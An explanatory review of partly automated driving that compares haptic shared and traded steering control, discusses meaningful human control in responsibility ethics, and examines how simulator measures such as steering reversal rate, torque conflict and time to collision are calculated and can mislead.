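# Behavioural driving measures, automated control modes and meaningful human control

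## Ways of sharing control with a car, and what meaningful human control requires

A partly automated car can steer, brake and accelerate while a human driver supervises it and stays responsible for what happens. Engineers divide the steering between driver and machine in several ways, called control modes. To compare the modes, researchers record how hard the driver pushes on the steering wheel, how often the steering changes direction and how far the car strays from its path. Some hope to use the same recordings to judge whether the driver has meaningful human control, a term from ethics for control that makes it fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does.

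George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, built a case of this kind in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. A car travels at 50 km/h along a two-way rural road and overtakes slower traffic. At one point the automation steers into the path of a motorcyclist, as it would if its sensors had missed the motorcycle. The car gives no alarm or takeover request, which makes this a silent automation failure. The car hits the motorcyclist unless the driver turns the wheel in time.

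Suppose the driver does turn the wheel in time. The steering record contains the force that the driver and the automation each applied to the wheel, and the car's path. An analyst can use it to work out when the driver began to resist and how narrowly the car missed the motorcyclist. It is much less clear what the record could show about the driver's control, because the driver may have been watching the motorcyclist for ten seconds or may have jerked the wheel in fright. The torque data also don't indicate who should have been held responsible for the crash if the driver had been half a second slower.

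### What the driver of a Level 2 car has to do

George and colleagues modelled the failure on Level 2 automation, which covers most driving automation now on sale. The levels come from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, and run from 0, where the human does all the driving, to 5, where the machine can drive on any road a human could. At Level 2, the system controls both steering and speed, and the human does the rest, mainly watching the road and correcting the system. According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an education campaign, a person using such a system counts as driving even when they are not steering and both feet are off the pedals.

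The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets rules for approving such cars in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which gives this division of duties legal force in countries that apply it. The driver remains responsible throughout. Manufacturers must let the driver override the system at any time, and they must design it so that a driver can cope with what it does, including when it fails, allowing for human reaction time. The drafters noted that as a system improves, drivers trust it more and supervise it less closely. They also noted that driver monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly detect mind-wandering.

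Supervised automation assumes that a supervisor can step in and perform like someone who has been driving manually all along. Heikoop and Hagenzieker (2018), in *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, thought this expectation misplaced because skills deteriorate when people stop using them. The supervisor's job is also changing. In January 2026 a UNECE working party endorsed amendments that allow more hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres. Norway's delegate warned that the amendments might bring Level 2 too close to automated driving proper, according to session notes on the regulatory site GlobalAutoRegs.

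### One override, followed through the wheel

A car's level of automation determines who must watch the road. It does not specify how the forces of the driver and the automation combine at the steering wheel, which can differ completely between two Level 2 cars.

In manual driving, the driver sees the motorcyclist and turns the wheel. The driver has nothing to override, because their torque (turning force, in newton metres, Nm) is the only steering input.

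A human and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. Sheridan and Verplank drew this distinction in 1978, as de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink recount in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022).

Haptic shared control is a form of sharing in which driver and automation both apply force to the steering wheel at once. The torques add up, as they do in *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), a system for teaching advanced driving skills on a race track:

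τ(wheel) = τ(driver) + τ(automation)

The sum of the driver's and the automation's torques determines the steering command. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the automation pulls towards the motorcyclist with 1.5 Nm. If the driver feels the pull and pushes back with 1 Nm, the turn only weakens, but a push of 2 Nm leaves a net 0.5 Nm in the other direction and turns the wheel away from the motorcyclist. The automation stays on and keeps pulling towards its target path, called the reference trajectory, so the driver has to hold the car off that path by force. When the driver relaxes, the car heads back to it.

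In traded control either the driver or the automation steers, and authority passes between them. George and colleagues set the handover threshold at 0.2 Nm of driver torque, below which the automation steers alone. When the driver sees the motorcyclist and pushes the wheel with more than 0.2 Nm, the automation's authority drops to zero and the driver steers as in manual driving, with no counterforce. After the driver's torque has stayed under the threshold for more than a second, the automation's torque gradually builds up again until it has full authority or the driver pushes again. A driver who has swerved clear and then holds the wheel lightly will therefore hand authority back, intentionally or not.

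George and colleagues deliberately kept both versions simple, leaving out features that a real product might have, such as audible requests to take over. Other traded systems transfer control at the press of a button, or automatically, as emergency braking does. A warning by itself belongs to neither mode, since the driver still decides and acts alone. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) similarly excludes warnings from its levels because they do not change the driver's role.

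### The dispute over sharing and trading

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink argued about the two modes in front of their students for ten years before they published the debate. They agree on the problem, which de Winter sets out as six pitfalls of automation:

- Loss of situation and mode awareness: the supervisor loses track of the traffic, or of what the system is currently doing.
- Deskilling: manual skill fades without practice. The evidence among users of automation is only correlational, and in a laboratory study from 1958 people who had not practised a tracking task for a year or two recovered in about fifteen minutes.
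- Unbalanced workload: long stretches with little to do, then too much at once when the system fails.
- Behavioural adaptation: people use up the added safety in some other way. Drivers in one simulator drove faster once they had adaptive cruise control.
- Misuse: relying on the automation more than its performance justifies.
- Disuse: leaving it off when it would help, often after false alarms.

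Abbink attributes these pitfalls to trading control, not to automation itself. Trading works in aviation because airlines select and train their pilots and a pilot usually has time to respond. Drivers have neither advantage. A driver who shares control feels through the wheel what the automation is doing, stays engaged, and notices its limits sooner. Abbink's best evidence is a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, in which the sensors failed silently just before a curve. Drivers with haptic shared control stayed in their lane, while all the drivers with traded control ran off the road. Abbink concludes that drivers should share control as long as the law holds them responsible.

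De Winter replies that sharing control helps little in ordinary driving. In one simulator study on a narrow road, drivers were on average 8.7 cm from the lane centre when steering manually and 7.4 cm with haptic shared control. On a wider road the improvement was more substantial, from 23 cm to 14 or 16 cm, but a car 23 cm off centre is hardly in danger. Drivers in the narrow-road study also sped up with shared control, from 105.7 to 113.3 km/h, so shared control does not eliminate behavioural adaptation. When driver and automation disagree about a lane change, they push against each other, and an annoyed driver may switch the system off. De Winter accepts the result for the failure before a curve but doubts that such a coincidence happens often.

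De Winter adds a calculation based on a simulator study of emergency steering around a pedestrian. He assumes that the automation acts correctly in 99% of emergencies and steers into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. In 1,000 emergencies, he expects 10 collisions if the automation steers alone, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance. This is a serious argument about emergencies, but it applies less to long supervised drives, where the problem is lapses in attention. Abbink excludes emergency systems from the comparison because no driver relies on them in normal driving, but De Winter calls that exclusion a debating trick.

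Petermeijer thinks each of them has a different kind of road in mind. Traded control suits simple surroundings, where the system can announce a handover well in advance. Shared control suits moderately complex ones, where errors come without notice and the driver has to correct them immediately. He also finds a weak point in Abbink's case, because there is little evidence that a driver with hands on the wheel is paying attention. Drivers could be holding the wheel while thinking about something else, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer attention from steering data.

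Abbink and De Winter predict different effects of shared control on drivers, most of which instruments can record. Abbink predicts faster recovery from silent failures and fewer signs of overreliance. De Winter predicts opposing torques, irritation and higher speeds, with little benefit in routine driving.

### Tracking and tracing

Abbink also argues on moral grounds that leaving drivers legally responsible for failures that their role makes hard to catch makes scapegoats of them. He considers this a lack of meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed such a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* and extended it to self-driving cars.

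They first reject two simple criteria for meaningful human control, both of which a driver would meet just by keeping a hand on the steering wheel. Being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is also in the loop. Making a substantial causal difference to the outcome is not enough either, if the person cannot respond properly under the circumstances or misjudges what the system can do.

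One account of meaningful human control builds on the work of the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Applying this view to humans and machines acting together gives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. A system can produce good results without doing this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It gave the right answers, but it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A car might likewise pass a motorcyclist safely only because the lane markings happened to run that way. Tracking therefore depends on what the system would have done if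 the facts or the reasons had been different. *CARE-Drive* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI models that make driving decisions, takes a similar approach by checking whether the decisions respond systematically to explicit human reasons. It tests the model's decisions and does not involve the driver's steering.

Whose reasons count is a moral question, and they may be those of designers or lawmakers as well as drivers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have an automated car follow the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but possibly not one driver's personal interpretation of them. A car that resists its driver may therefore still be tracking the right reasons. They also count the human operators as part of the system. On the rural road, the automation alone does not respond to the motorcyclist, but car and driver together may still satisfy the condition if the driver would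 catch such errors in a sufficient range of circumstances. One successful swerve is weak evidence that the driver would.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person need not be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to respond at the time of the crash but is still responsible, because responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. The condition fails when no single person has both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The equivalent on the road would be engineers who know that their detector misses motorcycles but consider crashes the driver's responsibility,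 and a driver who accepts responsibility in principle but believes the car detects everything.

### Four properties to design for

Engineers cannot build directly from conditions this abstract. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore derived four properties from them. (Abbink is a co-author, both of that paper and of the Delft experiment.)

The system should have an explicit moral operational design domain and stay inside it. Car makers already define an operational design domain, the roads, weather and traffic in which a system can function. The moral version also specifies where the system ought to function. A car may be able to hold its lane on a narrow road full of motorcycles, but its makers may decide that the system should not operate there because its detector misses too many motorcycles. A geofence, a boundary drawn on the car's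 map, could enforce that decision.

Human and machine should have compatible representations of each other and of the situation. The most obvious failure is a mismatch about who has control. For example, nobody is steering if the driver believes the car is doing it while the car's software has assigned the steering to the driver.

The people involved need the ability and authority to control the system, in proportion to their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a consistency rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. A car that alerts its driver only at the last second breaks this rule, because the driver has full authority over the wheel but no time to use it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard shared control as a promising way to keep ability and authority in balance, as does Abbink.

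Finally, the machine's actions should have explicit links to humans who are aware of their moral responsibility. People should know their responsibility when they make a decision. For example, a car that pulls over at the scene of an accident should remind its driver of the duty to help. It should also be easy to trace an outcome back to the human decisions that led to it. After a collision with the motorcyclist, investigators should be able to establish who approved the detector for that kind of road, as well as what the driver did.

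Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but do not claim that they are sufficient. Each property is a matter of degree, and the researchers set no minimum for any of them.

### Three questions about one driver

The driver who has just missed the motorcyclist raises three questions that must be answered separately.

Within the limits of the experiment, sensor data can show whether the control modes produce different behaviour. A difference may still come more from the torque rules than from the driver, because in the Delft version of traded control the counterforce disappears at 0.2 Nm no matter who is holding the wheel.

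To learn whether drivers feel in control, researchers have to ask them. George and colleagues did so after every run, using rating questions they matched to three of the four properties. They left out the fourth, the moral operational design domain, because it was the same in both modes.

Whether drivers are in control in the sense the theory requires depends on what they understood about the car, whether they had time to act, and what other people had decided long before the trip. Drivers' feelings also have some bearing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a weapon may fall outside meaningful human control if its commander has no sense of owning its actions, and a driver's sense of responsibility could matter in the same way. But drivers can also feel fully in control when they are not, for example when the car's alarm is going to sound one second too late.

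## How the behavioural measures are calculated and what changes them

A driving simulator records the angle of the steering wheel, the torques on it and the position of every vehicle many times a second. To compare control modes, researchers reduce each drive to a few numbers, using thresholds and time windows that they have to choose. Teams often make different choices but use the same name for the result. SAE International's *Operational Definitions of Driving Performance Measures and Statistics* (2023) is an attempt to make such studies comparable by giving each measure one name and one definition.

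The table lists the eight measures that George and colleagues predicted would differ between haptic shared control and traded control, and what they took each to indicate.

| Measure | Unit | Taken to indicate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering reversal rate | reversals per minute or per second | the driver's control effort |
| Torque conflict | share of time, Nm or Nm² | disagreement between driver and automation |
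| Takeover count | number per drive | how often the driver's intentions differed from the automation's behaviour |
| Maximum steering torque | Nm | the driver's control effort |
| Trajectory deviation | m | how much the driver contributed to the car's path |
| Root-mean-square jerk | m/s³ | lack of smoothness |
| Reaction time | s | how late the driver responded to an error |
| Minimum time to collision | s | how critical the encounter was (lower is worse) |

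Every one of these numbers can also change for reasons that have little to do with the driver.

### Counting steering reversals

A driver who keeps correcting the car's course turns the wheel back and forth. The steering reversal rate is a count of these movements per unit of time, leaving out any that are smaller than a chosen angle, the gap size. Researchers had used such counts for decades, mostly without a precise definition, when Markkula and Engström (2006), in *A Steering Wheel Reversal Rate Metric*, supplied one in the form of an algorithm. SAE International has since made it a standard, down to the code, according to Markkula, in *Steering wheel reversal rate metric implementation*. It works as follows:

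1. Smooth the recorded wheel angle with a low-pass filter, which removes fast jitter. The analyst chooses the cut-off frequency. A cut-off of 0.6 Hz, for example, suppresses movements that repeat more often than about every 1.7 seconds.
2. Find the stationary points, where the wheel momentarily stops turning. To do this, subtract each sample from the next one and mark the places where the difference is zero or about to change sign.
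3. Count the upward reversals. Take the first stationary point as the base and go through the later ones in order. If a point is higher than the base by at least the gap size, count one reversal and make that point the new base. If a point is lower than the base, make it the new base without counting anything. Otherwise keep the old base and go on.
4. Count the downward reversals by flipping the sign of all the angles and repeating step 3.
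5. Add the two counts and divide by the length of the recording in minutes.

Suppose the wheel stops at 0, 1.5, 0.8, 2.1 and −0.3 degrees, in that order, making movements of 1.5, 0.7, 1.3 and 2.4 degrees. With a gap size of 0.5 degrees, all four count. With a gap size of 1 degree, three count, because the movement from 1.5 to 0.8 is too small. With a gap size of 2 degrees, neither upward movement is large enough by itself, but the algorithm keeps the base at 0 until the wheel reaches 2.1. It therefore counts the whole rise as one reversal and the final fall as another.

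| Gap size | Upward | Downward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5° | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1° | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2° | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If these movements took six seconds, the same steering would have a reversal rate of 40, 30 or 20 per minute. At 1 degree, the method counts two upward reversals in a row, so a "reversal" isn't always a change of direction. A pause in the middle of a long turn is also a stationary point, and can split the turn into two reversals.

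### How the gap size affects the result

Markkula and Engström tested the settings on recordings from HASTE, a European project on distracted driving. Some drivers did a visual task, looking for an upward-pointing arrow on a display and answering on a touch screen. Others did a purely mental task, keeping track of certain sounds in a sequence. The recordings covered 48 drivers in each of two simulators and 24 drivers on a Swedish motorway.

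The two tasks affected steering differently, so the best gap size for detecting each one also differed. Drivers who had looked away at the display made an abrupt correction when they looked back at the road, usually of 2 to 6 degrees. The best gap size for this visual task was 2 to 4 degrees on straight roads and 5 degrees or more in curves. Drivers who were listening to the sounds made many more tiny corrections, mostly smaller than 1 degree. This mental task was easiest to distinguish from ordinary driving with a gap size of 0.1 or 0.5 degrees, and 0.1 was the finest angle the sensor could resolve.

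Markkula and Engström recommend a gap size of 0.1 degrees with a 2 Hz filter to detect mental load, and 3 degrees with a 0.6 Hz filter to detect visual load. The best gap size for visual load can be anywhere from 2 to 5 degrees, depending on factors such as the steering of the car or simulator, so they suggest calculating the reversal rate for a range of gap sizes and using the most sensitive one. This is reasonable for exploring data but risky for testing a hypothesis, because a researcher who tries eight gap sizes and keeps the one with the largest difference will sometimes pick a chance result. Their own comparison of the reversal rate with other measures has a milder version of this problem, because they used the best setting for each measure in each driving condition.

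They also found that curves often affected the steering data more than the tasks did. In *Identifying cognitive distraction using steering wheel reversal rates*, Kountouriotis, Spyridakos and colleagues (2016) had 16 people drive on straight and curved rural roads in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Reversals of at least 2.5 degrees averaged 1.1 per minute on the straight sections and 11.6 in the curves. Reversals of at least 0.5 degrees rose from 25.8 to 40.2 per minute. Two control modes tested on slightly different roads could therefore produce different reversal rates even if the drivers behaved the same way.

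The Leeds drivers also did three distracting tasks: counting backwards in sevens, searching for an arrow on a screen beside the steering wheel, and searching for an arrow on the back of the car ahead. They gave all their answers aloud, so that reaching for a screen could not disturb their steering. Only the search on the screen beside the wheel, which made them look away from the road, produced more 2.5-degree reversals than undistracted driving. All three tasks produced more 0.5-degree reversals, and counting backwards produced the most. This supports the earlier finding that small and large reversals reflect different behaviour. However, the experiment was small, and Kountouriotis and colleagues did not measure whether the three tasks were equally difficult.

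Kountouriotis and colleagues note that most earlier studies had used a single gap size, usually 1 degree, as the Delft experiment later did. At 1 degree, the count leaves out most of the small corrections that come with mental load but includes the larger ones that follow a glance away and many that the road requires. This gap size may still be a sensible choice for comparing control modes, but the distraction studies can't settle that, because a control mode is not a distraction and may cause steering corrections of a different typical size.

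The drivers in both of these studies steered by themselves, so they made every reversal. When the automation in a partly automated car also turns the wheel, the wheel angle reflects the combined effect of the driver and the automation. In traded control, the automation can make dozens of small corrections while the driver's hands are off the wheel, and these all count towards the reversal rate. An analyst studying the driver's effort would also have to look at the driver's torque.

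### More reversals or fewer

A high reversal rate does not necessarily mean poor control, as studies of distracted drivers show. When the Leeds drivers counted backwards, they made more small reversals and kept a steadier position in the lane. Markkula and Engström report the same combination from the HASTE experiments, where mental tasks increased steering activity and reduced the variation in lane position, while visual tasks increased both. Kountouriotis and colleagues leave open whether the extra small reversals are fine-tuning or erratic steering. An older review, *Steering Reversals, Measures of Driver Performance and Steering Task Difficulty*, compared reversal rates with other measures from two controlled experiments and concluded that the rates indicate how difficult the steering task is, not necessarily how well the driver performs it.

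Researchers generally expect drivers to make more steering wheel reversals when the driving task gets harder, but several studies have found significantly fewer. Macdonald and Hoffmann (1980), in *Review of Relationships Between Steering Wheel Reversal Rate and Driving Task Demand*, argue that the direction of the change depends on how difficult the task is relative to the driver's capacity to cope with it. Presumably, a driver with capacity to spare responds to a harder task with more corrections, while a driver already at the limit starts to let small errors go.

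If higher demand makes some drivers steer more and others steer less, an average over many drivers can hide a strong effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty people each make 20 steering reversals per minute in one control mode. In a second, more demanding mode, ten of them cope by steering more actively and make 26 per minute, while the other ten are overloaded and make 14. The average is 20 in both modes, although every driver's reversal rate has changed by 30%. The same thing can happen within a single drive if someone copes well on the straight sections and becomes overloaded while overtaking.

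The argument also makes it easy to excuse a measure that fails to show a difference, since any null result could be due to opposite effects cancelling out. A researcher using it should check whether individual drivers changed in opposite directions, and preferably measure their workload independently.

### Torque conflict

Driver and automation are in torque conflict when they turn the wheel in opposite directions. If torque to the left is positive and torque to the right is negative, this happens whenever

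τ(driver) × τ(automation) < 0

Researchers have turned this condition into at least three different scores. *A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts* (Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues, 2018) records only whether there is a conflict at each moment, so the average score is the share of time in conflict. *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority* (Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2019) reports the average size of the opposing torques. George and colleagues multiply the two torques and reverse the sign, counting only torques above a threshold, which gives a result in Nm².

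In the earlier example of an override, the automation pulled towards the motorcyclist with 1.5 Nm and the driver pushed back with either 1 or 2 Nm. The score that only records whether there is a conflict is the same for both pushes. The product of the two torques is 1.5 Nm² for the weaker push, which fails to turn the car away, and 3 Nm² for the stronger one, which succeeds. A driver with more control over the outcome can therefore have a higher conflict score.

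Averaging over a whole drive loses more information. If the stronger push lasts three seconds in a drive of 103 seconds, about the length of a run at Delft, and there is no other conflict, the average is 0.09 Nm². A driver and an automation that push against each other with 0.3 Nm throughout the drive produce the same average. George and colleagues concluded after their experiment that averages over whole trials are too coarse to capture such moments, and recommended looking at individual events.

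The design of the automation also has a large effect on torque conflict. Scholtens and colleagues had the same sixteen people drive through the same curves with two versions of haptic shared control. The older version corrected deviations from the lane centre. The newer one followed a path based on how these people had steered manually, and added a feedforward torque, which helps turn the wheel into a curve even when the car is exactly on its path. With the newer version, there were 2.3 times fewer conflicts and drivers applied 3.2 times less torque.

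Making the automation imitate the average driver more accurately does not always reduce conflict. The path in Scholtens and colleagues' newer version matched the average manual path to within 0.04 m in right-hand curves and 0.17 m in left-hand ones, yet drivers had more conflicts in the right-hand curves. Scholtens and colleagues suggest that the left-hand path happened to let drivers cut the corner on entry, as they wanted to.

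Torque conflict also depends on how stiffly the driver and the automation hold the wheel. Haptic controllers often include a virtual spring that pulls the wheel back to the automation's target angle. Zwaan and colleagues simulated a conflict in which the controller used a stiffer spring and the driver stiffened their arms in response. The opposing torques grew, but the driver's response largely cancelled the spring's effect on the wheel angle.

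Zwaan and colleagues then tested fourteen drivers in a simulator. On narrow stretches of road, a controller that was always stiff produced more conflict torque than two that stiffened only when the car was about to cross a lane edge, with no significant difference in safety margins. They also point out that an earlier controller of this kind had inflated conflict torques by pulling towards the lane centre. Drivers are usually content with any position in the lane that feels safe, so the controller created much of the conflict unnecessarily.

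Traffic researchers use the word "conflict" differently. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) quotes the standard definition of a traffic conflict as a situation in which road users come so close to each other that they risk colliding unless one of them changes course or speed. A study that reports "conflict counts" may mean either kind, and one can rise while the other falls. A driver who steers early and hard against the automation has a torque conflict and may thereby avoid a traffic conflict. A driver who is asleep with their hands in their lap has no torque conflict, even when the car is heading for the motorcyclist.

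### Takeovers and maximum torque

A takeover has a clear meaning in traded control, but in haptic shared control the automation stays engaged throughout, so researchers have to count some other event. George and colleagues counted each onset of torque conflict. Takeover counts in the two modes therefore measure different events, and they could differ even if drivers pushed the wheel in exactly the same way.

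The count also depends on when one takeover ends and the next begins. A driver who eases off for half a second in the middle of a swerve has taken over twice if every new push counts, but only once if the torque has to stay low for a full second before another takeover can be counted. The count doesn't measure duration either, so a driver who takes the wheel once and keeps it for the rest of the drive has a lower count than one who nudges the automation ten times.

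Maximum steering torque is simpler to calculate. It is the largest torque that the driver applies during the drive, regardless of direction:

maximum torque = max |τ(driver)|

The score is a maximum, so one startled jerk of the wheel can determine it. It also depends on how much resistance the driver has to overcome, and automation is only one source of resistance. Scholtens and colleagues, who measured average torque instead of the maximum, found that drivers applied 2.8 times more torque when driving manually than with the newer haptic controller. In manual driving there was no automation to oppose them, but they needed the torque to turn the wheel. A low value can therefore mean that the driver and the automation agree, or that the automation is doing most of the steering.

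### Deviation from a path that may be unsafe

To calculate trajectory deviation, an analyst takes the distance d between the car and the nearest point of the reference path at each of N moments, and computes the root mean square:

deviation = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N]

Squaring the distances gives large departures extra weight. The formula uses the nearest point on the path regardless of timing, so a car that follows the path exactly but several seconds late has a deviation of zero.

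Whether a low deviation is good depends on where the reference path leads. In an ordinary lane-keeping experiment, the path usually runs along or near the lane centre, so a small deviation is a fair sign of accurate steering. At Delft, the reference path led into the motorcyclist, so a car that followed it perfectly would have crashed with a deviation of zero.

A large deviation doesn't prove that a driver intervened well either. Suppose two drivers each travel 1,400 m at constant speed, about the same distance as in the Delft drives. One follows the reference path except for a 60 m stretch, where they stay 2 m away from it to pass the motorcyclist safely. Their deviation is √(60 × 2² / 1,400), or 0.41 m. The other driver stays 0.41 m off the path throughout and gets the same score, but may well hit the motorcyclist. To tell the two apart, an analyst has to calculate the deviation separately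 for the stretch where the path is dangerous, and record which way the car deviated.

George and colleagues treated deviation as a measure of how far the driver had contributed to the car's behaviour, not as an error. They reasoned that a driver who never deviates has relied fully on the automation. This interpretation makes more sense when the path is faulty, but it also has exceptions. An attentive driver who agrees with the automation for a whole drive may have zero deviation, yet still contributes by supervising it.

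Measuring from the lane centre instead creates other problems. A car that moves into the opposite lane to overtake is several metres from the centre of its own lane, and such deliberate manoeuvres can dominate the measure. Markkula and Engström note that researchers have to remove lane changes from the data before calculating such measures. Many studies, including the one at Leeds, report the standard deviation of lateral position, which measures how much the car's position varies around its average. A driver who stays exactly half a metre left of the centre has a standard deviation of zero and a root-mean-square deviation of 0.5 m.

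### Jerk

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Passengers notice it when a driver brakes or turns abruptly. With j(x) for jerk along the direction of travel and j(y) for jerk to the side, the score for a whole drive is the root mean square of both together:

RMS jerk = √[average of (j(x)² + j(y)²)]

Some jerk comes from the road. A car that enters a bend with a radius of 100 m at 50 km/h must reach a sideways acceleration of 1.9 m/s². If it does so over two seconds, the average sideways jerk is about 1 m/s³, which the driver can avoid only by slowing down or taking the bend differently. An emergency swerve also raises the jerk score, even when it prevents a crash. Jerk is therefore best for comparing routine driving on identical roads.

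The calculation is also sensitive to measurement errors. Deriving jerk from the car's position takes three differentiations, which greatly magnify small errors. With 100 samples per second, an error of 1 cm in a single sample produces a false jerk of at least 10,000 m/s³ unless the analyst smooths the data first, and the amount of smoothing then affects the result. Simulators largely avoid this problem because the software records the car's exact motion. However, the simulator at Delft did not move, so drivers could see an abrupt manoeuvre but could not feel it. In a real car, feeling the jerk might have made them steer differently.

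### Reaction time

Reaction time is the interval between the start of an error and the driver's response:

reaction time = t(response) − t(error begins)

Many experiments measure reaction time from the start of an alarm. When the automation fails silently, researchers have to choose the starting point. George and colleagues used the moment when the automation's torque started to change rapidly. At that moment the car has barely begun to turn, so a driver who is watching the road cannot yet see anything wrong, although a driver with their hands on the wheel may already feel it. The reaction time therefore includes the time the error takes to become noticeable, which may differ between control modes even for equally alert drivers.

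Analysts also need a rule for when the interval ends. A low torque threshold may count a shift of grip as a response, whereas a high one registers the response late. If the rule differs between the modes, as it did at Delft, part of any difference in reaction time may come from the rule. Drivers who never respond have no reaction time, and leaving them out makes the mode with the most missed failures look faster than it was.

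Some studies record only whether the driver responded within a certain number of seconds, rather than an exact reaction time. The length of this window affects the result. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026), a study of lane-keeping systems in production cars, compares windows of 2, 3 and 5 seconds. A risk ratio based on the drivers' responses fell from 1.72 with the 2-second window to 1.56 with the 5-second window. The study's conclusions stayed the same, but anyone comparing its figures with another study's would need to know the window.

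### Minimum time to collision

Time to collision is the time left before two road users would collide if neither changed its motion. For one vehicle following another on a straight road, *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) gives the usual formula, which amounts to

time to collision = gap between the vehicles / closing speed

A car travelling at 50 km/h, 10 m behind a motorcyclist riding at 40 km/h, closes the gap at 2.8 m/s, so the time to collision is 3.6 seconds. If the following vehicle isn't closing the gap, the time to collision is infinite.

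This formula does not work for a collision from the side. Suppose the car is level with the motorcyclist, at the same speed and one metre away, and drifts towards them at half a metre per second. They will collide in two seconds, but the distance between them along the road is not shrinking, so the formula gives infinity. The Delft failure could have caused a side collision, so the researchers used a two-dimensional version by Jiao (2023), in *A fast calculation of two-dimensional Time-to-Collision*. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes the algorithm, which draws a rectangle around each vehicle, finds how far apart the rectangles are along the direction of their relative motion, and divides this distance by their relative speed. If the rectangles would miss each other, the value is again infinite.

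Both versions assume that nobody changes speed or direction. Jiao warns that this assumption may not suit slow interactions in which people deliberately adjust to each other. It also becomes less realistic the further ahead one looks. *HERMES* (2026), a study of traffic conflicts at intersections, cites evidence that time to collision performed worse when used to predict more than about two seconds ahead. The study favours combining several measures over relying on a single threshold.

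Researchers often use time to collision to count traffic conflicts, so the count depends on the threshold they choose. *Addressing unobserved heterogeneity at road user level* (2022), a study of a toll plaza, counts a slight conflict below 3 seconds and a severe one below 1.5 seconds. An encounter with a time to collision of 2 seconds would count as a conflict in a study that used the 3-second threshold but not in one that used only the 1.5-second threshold.

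For a single dangerous event, researchers commonly use the lowest value during the event instead of a cut-off. This minimum shows how critical the worst moment was but not how long the danger lasted. It also gives little indication of who resolved the situation, since the driver, the automation or the motorcyclist might have moved away. If a driver corrects the car before it is ever on a collision course, the minimum is infinite and cannot be averaged. The analyst has to replace it with an arbitrary maximum or leave it out, and leaving it out removes the earliest interventions from the comparison.

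## Earlier simulator comparisons of control modes

The Delft experiment compared one version of haptic shared control with one version of traded control. Earlier simulator studies, published between 2014 and 2023, covered other versions of both modes, other kinds of failure and other roads. They help to show whether a measure differs between two drives because of the control mode, the way engineers tuned the automation, or what the driver had to do in traffic.

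### Obstacles that only one of them could detect

In *Who's the Boss?* (2020), Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues had eleven people drive a simulated military vehicle at 36 km/h along a winding road with ten obstacles on its centre line. The drivers had to keep to the centre line and steer around the obstacles, which came into view about four seconds ahead. In each run, the researchers hid two obstacles from the driver and two others from the automation. The drivers knew this would happen but not where, and no alarm sounded.

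Each driver did three runs with each of these schemes:

- In Autopilot, a form of traded control, the automation steered until the driver pressed a button on the wheel. The driver then steered alone until the next press.
- In Active Safety, also a form of traded control, the driver steered until the automation predicted a collision. The automation then turned the wheel itself, more forcefully than in the other schemes, and switched off once the car had cleared the obstacle.
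- In haptic shared control, the automation was weak enough for the driver to override it easily.

When the drivers and the automation also drove the course separately, each hit all the obstacles they could not detect and no others. If they had combined their abilities perfectly, they would have hit none. The table shows how often they hit an obstacle when driving together.

| Obstacles | Number per scheme | Active Safety | Haptic shared control | Autopilot |
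| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible to both | 198 | 3 (1.5%) | 1 (0.5%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| Hidden from the driver | 66 | 19 (28.8%) | 3 (4.5%) | 4 (6.1%) |
| Hidden from the automation | 66 | 0 (0%) | 2 (3.0%) | 1 (1.5%) |
| All | 330 | 22 (6.7%) | 6 (1.8%) | 10 (3.0%) |

The schemes did not differ significantly in the overall test (p = 0.398). But the difference was large and significant for obstacles hidden from the driver (p = 0.0007), with Active Safety worse than both alternatives.

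Pooling the obstacles shrank this difference between Active Safety and Autopilot from 22.7 percentage points to 3.6, because only a fifth of the obstacles were hidden from the driver. But dilution can't fully explain the null result, because 22 hits against 6 is still a big difference. A simple chi-square test on the totals gives p = 0.003, although it wrongly treats all 990 encounters as independent.

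The statistical model probably explains the rest. Bhardwaj and colleagues used logistic regression, which compares the odds of a hit on a logarithmic scale. Their test also seems to have given the three kinds of obstacle equal weight, as their averages for lateral deviation do. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hit in 66 to none is a very large improvement, but its size is very uncertain. Active Safety's perfect record with obstacles hidden from the automation could therefore cancel out its very poor record with those hidden from the driver. A p-value of 0.398 for such an average is not evidence that the schemes are equally safe.

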